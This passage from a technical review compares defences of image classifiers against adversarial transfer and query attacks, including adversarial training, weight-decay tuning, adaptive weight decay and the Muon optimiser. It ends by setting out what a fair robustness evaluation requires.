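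The results from query attacks suggest that the two defences work differently. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to perturbations, which helps against any attacker. The tuned settings left robust accuracy under query attacks roughly unchanged, so they probably only made the network less similar to the surrogates.

Tuning does better in ensembles. The best ensemble, with five members trained on separate data, came within seven points of adversarial training under transfer but was 24 points behind under query attack. The published differences imply the same three accuracies for adversarial training in every comparison, so Zimmer and Karame apparently compared all their ensembles with a single adversarially trained network. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks might have widened the gap.

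JPEG compression was 16 points worse than tuning for a single network under transfer. It was one point better in one kind of ensemble with separate data and five points better in the other. It may protect only against attackers who don't account for it. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study of query attacks by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective, but attackers easily overcame it once they took it into account.

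Training a network with tuned settings takes less compute than adversarial training. The tuned networks finish training early, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per network. However, finding those settings meant training many networks. A defender may be able to reuse the published settings, but may have to repeat the search for a new dataset or architecture.

All ten surrogates had default training, which probably makes both defences look stronger than they are. An adversarially trained network differs from an ordinary surrogate at least as much as a lightly regularised one does, and an attacker could train a surrogate closer to either one. Zimmer and Karame did not run white-box attacks, so their comparison can't show how much of each network's robustness would remain if the weights leaked.

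### Recent attacks against strong defences

Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers usually try new black-box attacks on weak targets with large budgets. They ran their own tests on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, using both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's answer.

LGV is a transfer attack that collects many slightly different versions of a surrogate by continuing to train it at a high learning rate. It succeeded on 90% of images against an undefended ResNet-50, but on only 3% against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training. No other attack on the adversarially trained network exceeded 17%, including those that used queries. In a separate test, taking five times as many steps raised each transfer attack's success rate on the defended network by at most about three percentage points.

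The defended network's gradients don't appear to be masked. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, succeeded on 44% of images, the query-based Square attack on 16%, and every pure transfer attack on 3% or less. This is the expected order when white-box attacks work properly.

The type of surrogate made a large difference. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of two attacks with ordinary and with adversarially trained surrogates. GHOST is a pure transfer attack that randomly alters the surrogate's connections, while BASES combines several surrogates and uses queries to set the weight of each. Swin-L is a large vision transformer that its developers trained adversarially with extensive data augmentation.

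| Attack and target | Ordinary surrogates | With adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, undefended ResNet-50 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| GHOST, robust Swin-L | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| BASES, undefended ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 17.9 |
| BASES, robust Swin-L | 1.3 | 12.6 |

GHOST became about 15 times as effective against Swin-L, a robust target, when the surrogate was also robust. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosines between input gradients and found that robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when their architectures were very different. The linear formula for transfer predicts this. An evaluation that uses only ordinary surrogates can therefore greatly understate the risk to a robust target.

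Even so, the best attack with robust surrogates fooled Swin-L on only about one image in eight, so adversarial training kept most of its protection against a better-matched attacker. In the LOTOS experiments, capping the surrogate's layer norms at the same level as the target's removed all of the cap's benefit. The datasets and budgets differ, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

White-box robustness only roughly predicted robustness to transfer attacks. The defence that ranked second against AutoAttack combined a robust network with an ordinary one, but several lower-ranked defences resisted transfer attacks better. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the defence vulnerable because it resembled the attacker's surrogates. Among networks with standard adversarial training, replacing ResNet-18 with a much larger Wide ResNet cut AutoAttack's success rate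 from 51% to 43%, while that of LGV, a transfer attack, stayed between 2% and 3%.

### Weight decay as an ingredient

The training recipe for Swin-L combined weight decay with pretraining, label smoothing and averaging of the weights over time. In adversarial training, weight decay is mainly used to limit robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising while accuracy on new perturbed images falls.

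Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that published methods used inconsistent basic settings, and that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. A difference that large can hide the benefit of a new defence or be mistaken for one, so comparing two adversarially trained networks means little unless both have well-chosen weight decay.

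A fixed strength is hard to choose. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, show that weak decay allows robust overfitting and strong decay stops the network from fitting its training data. Their method recalculates the strength at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert_2}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

Here $w$ is the vector of all the weights and $\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}$ is a constant the developer chooses. With a constant of 0.022, the pull towards zero is always about 2.2% as large as the gradient of the classification loss. If the gradient norm is 1 and the weight norm is 10, the decay strength is 0.0022, and it doubles if the gradient norm doubles. Averaging the strength over successive steps keeps it from changing abruptly.

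They compared this with the best fixed strength they found for each dataset. The table gives weight norm, clean accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Flowers is a dataset of flower photographs.

| Dataset | Best fixed decay | Adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 / 84.3 / 45.2 | 7.1 / 87.1 / 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 / 60.2 / 22.5 | 13.4 / 61.4 / 27.2 |
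| SVHN | 102.1 / 92.0 / 44.2 | 5.4 / 93.0 / 47.1 |
| Flowers | 19.9 / 91.0 / 32.4 | 13.9 / 90.4 / 39.2 |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, and clean accuracy usually rose with it. The smaller weights may not be the cause. On SVHN, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by three points, while on Flowers the norm fell by only 30% and robust accuracy rose by seven points. These networks also use batch normalisation, so smaller weights raise the effective learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the final weight norm was a fifth as large, which makes the effective rate about 25 times as high at the same nominal rate.

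With the Muon optimiser, weight decay also caps each layer's spectral norm at about $1/\lambda$. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that this cap also holds in adversarial training, with a small allowance for approximation errors in Muon's updates. They set $\lambda = 0.0005$, which gives every layer a cap of 2,000. Across 34 layers, the product of the norms could reach about $10^{112}$, so the theorem puts almost no useful limit on how far a perturbation can move the scores. Yan and colleagues describe the cap as a structural property, not a tight robustness certificate, and note that Muon doesn't always produce smaller spectral norms than stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

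Their experiments are more informative about the optimiser than about the ceiling. The next table gives clean accuracy, then white-box robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
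| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |

Muon clearly beat AdamW but was only about level with SGD, which puts no such ceiling on the weights. On ImageNet, SGD was ahead by three points of robust accuracy. The comparison also kept Muon's weight decay constant, so it didn't test whether a lower ceiling would make a network more robust. Robust overfitting also remained, with the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy under Muon falling from 46.7% at its best point to 43.8% at the end of training.

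None of these results shows how weight decay affects an adversarially trained network's resistance to transfer. Ghiasi and colleagues used AutoAttack, which attacks the target network directly. Yan and colleagues mention transfer tests, but their main results are white-box.

### What a fair test needs

Suya and colleagues show that an unequal comparison can easily mislead. Some researchers compared their new attack, which used extra knowledge, with older attacks that lacked it. When Suya and colleagues gave one of the older attacks access to surrogate models, the published claim no longer held. A defence can likewise look stronger than it is if its test leaves out resources that a real attacker would have.

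An attacker's most important resource against a weight-norm defence is the choice of surrogate. A fair test needs surrogates with several architectures and several strengths of weight decay or norm cap, including the target's own settings. It also needs adversarially trained surrogates and surrogates from flat regions of the loss, since both can transfer much better than ordinary ones. The relevant result for security is the target's accuracy against the most damaging surrogate, or against a perturbation computed on all of them together, because an average over surrogates can hide one that defeats the defence.

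The attacks also need enough time. Researchers often give every transfer attack the same number of steps, but Suya and colleagues point out that a real attacker cares about success within a given time. A fast attack can run for more steps in an hour than a slow one, and some attacks succeed much more often with more steps. The simplest remedy is to run each attack until its success rate stops rising.

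The defences being compared should have equal or nearly equal clean accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, as in the comparison with adversarial training, accounts for the images that a network gets wrong even without an attack, but it can't correct for the different features that a poorly trained network may use. It is better to train each defence at several strengths and compare versions with the same clean accuracy. The baselines should include a well-tuned adversarially trained network, because beating an undefended one is a low standard.

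Tests of a defence should include white-box and query attacks even if the defender worries only about transfer. A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack reveals gradient masking. The white-box result, together with measurements of gradient norm and alignment, also helps show whether the defence made the target less sensitive or only less similar to the surrogates. Protection that comes only from dissimilarity may disappear when the attacker uses a different surrogate.

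Tests need several perturbation budgets because a single one can hide a defence's effect. At 8/255, Zimmer and Karame's attack was too strong to reveal the effect of moderate changes in weight decay. At 4/255, most of Djilani and colleagues' transfer attacks failed on nearly every robust network, which hides differences between those networks.

Finally, the test needs repeated training runs. With 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and results can differ much more than that between training runs, judging by the scatter among Zimmer and Karame's lightest weight decay settings.

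None of the main studies of weight size meets all these conditions. Demontis and colleagues left out query attacks, Zimmer and Karame never changed the surrogates' training settings, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked with only one surrogate at a time.
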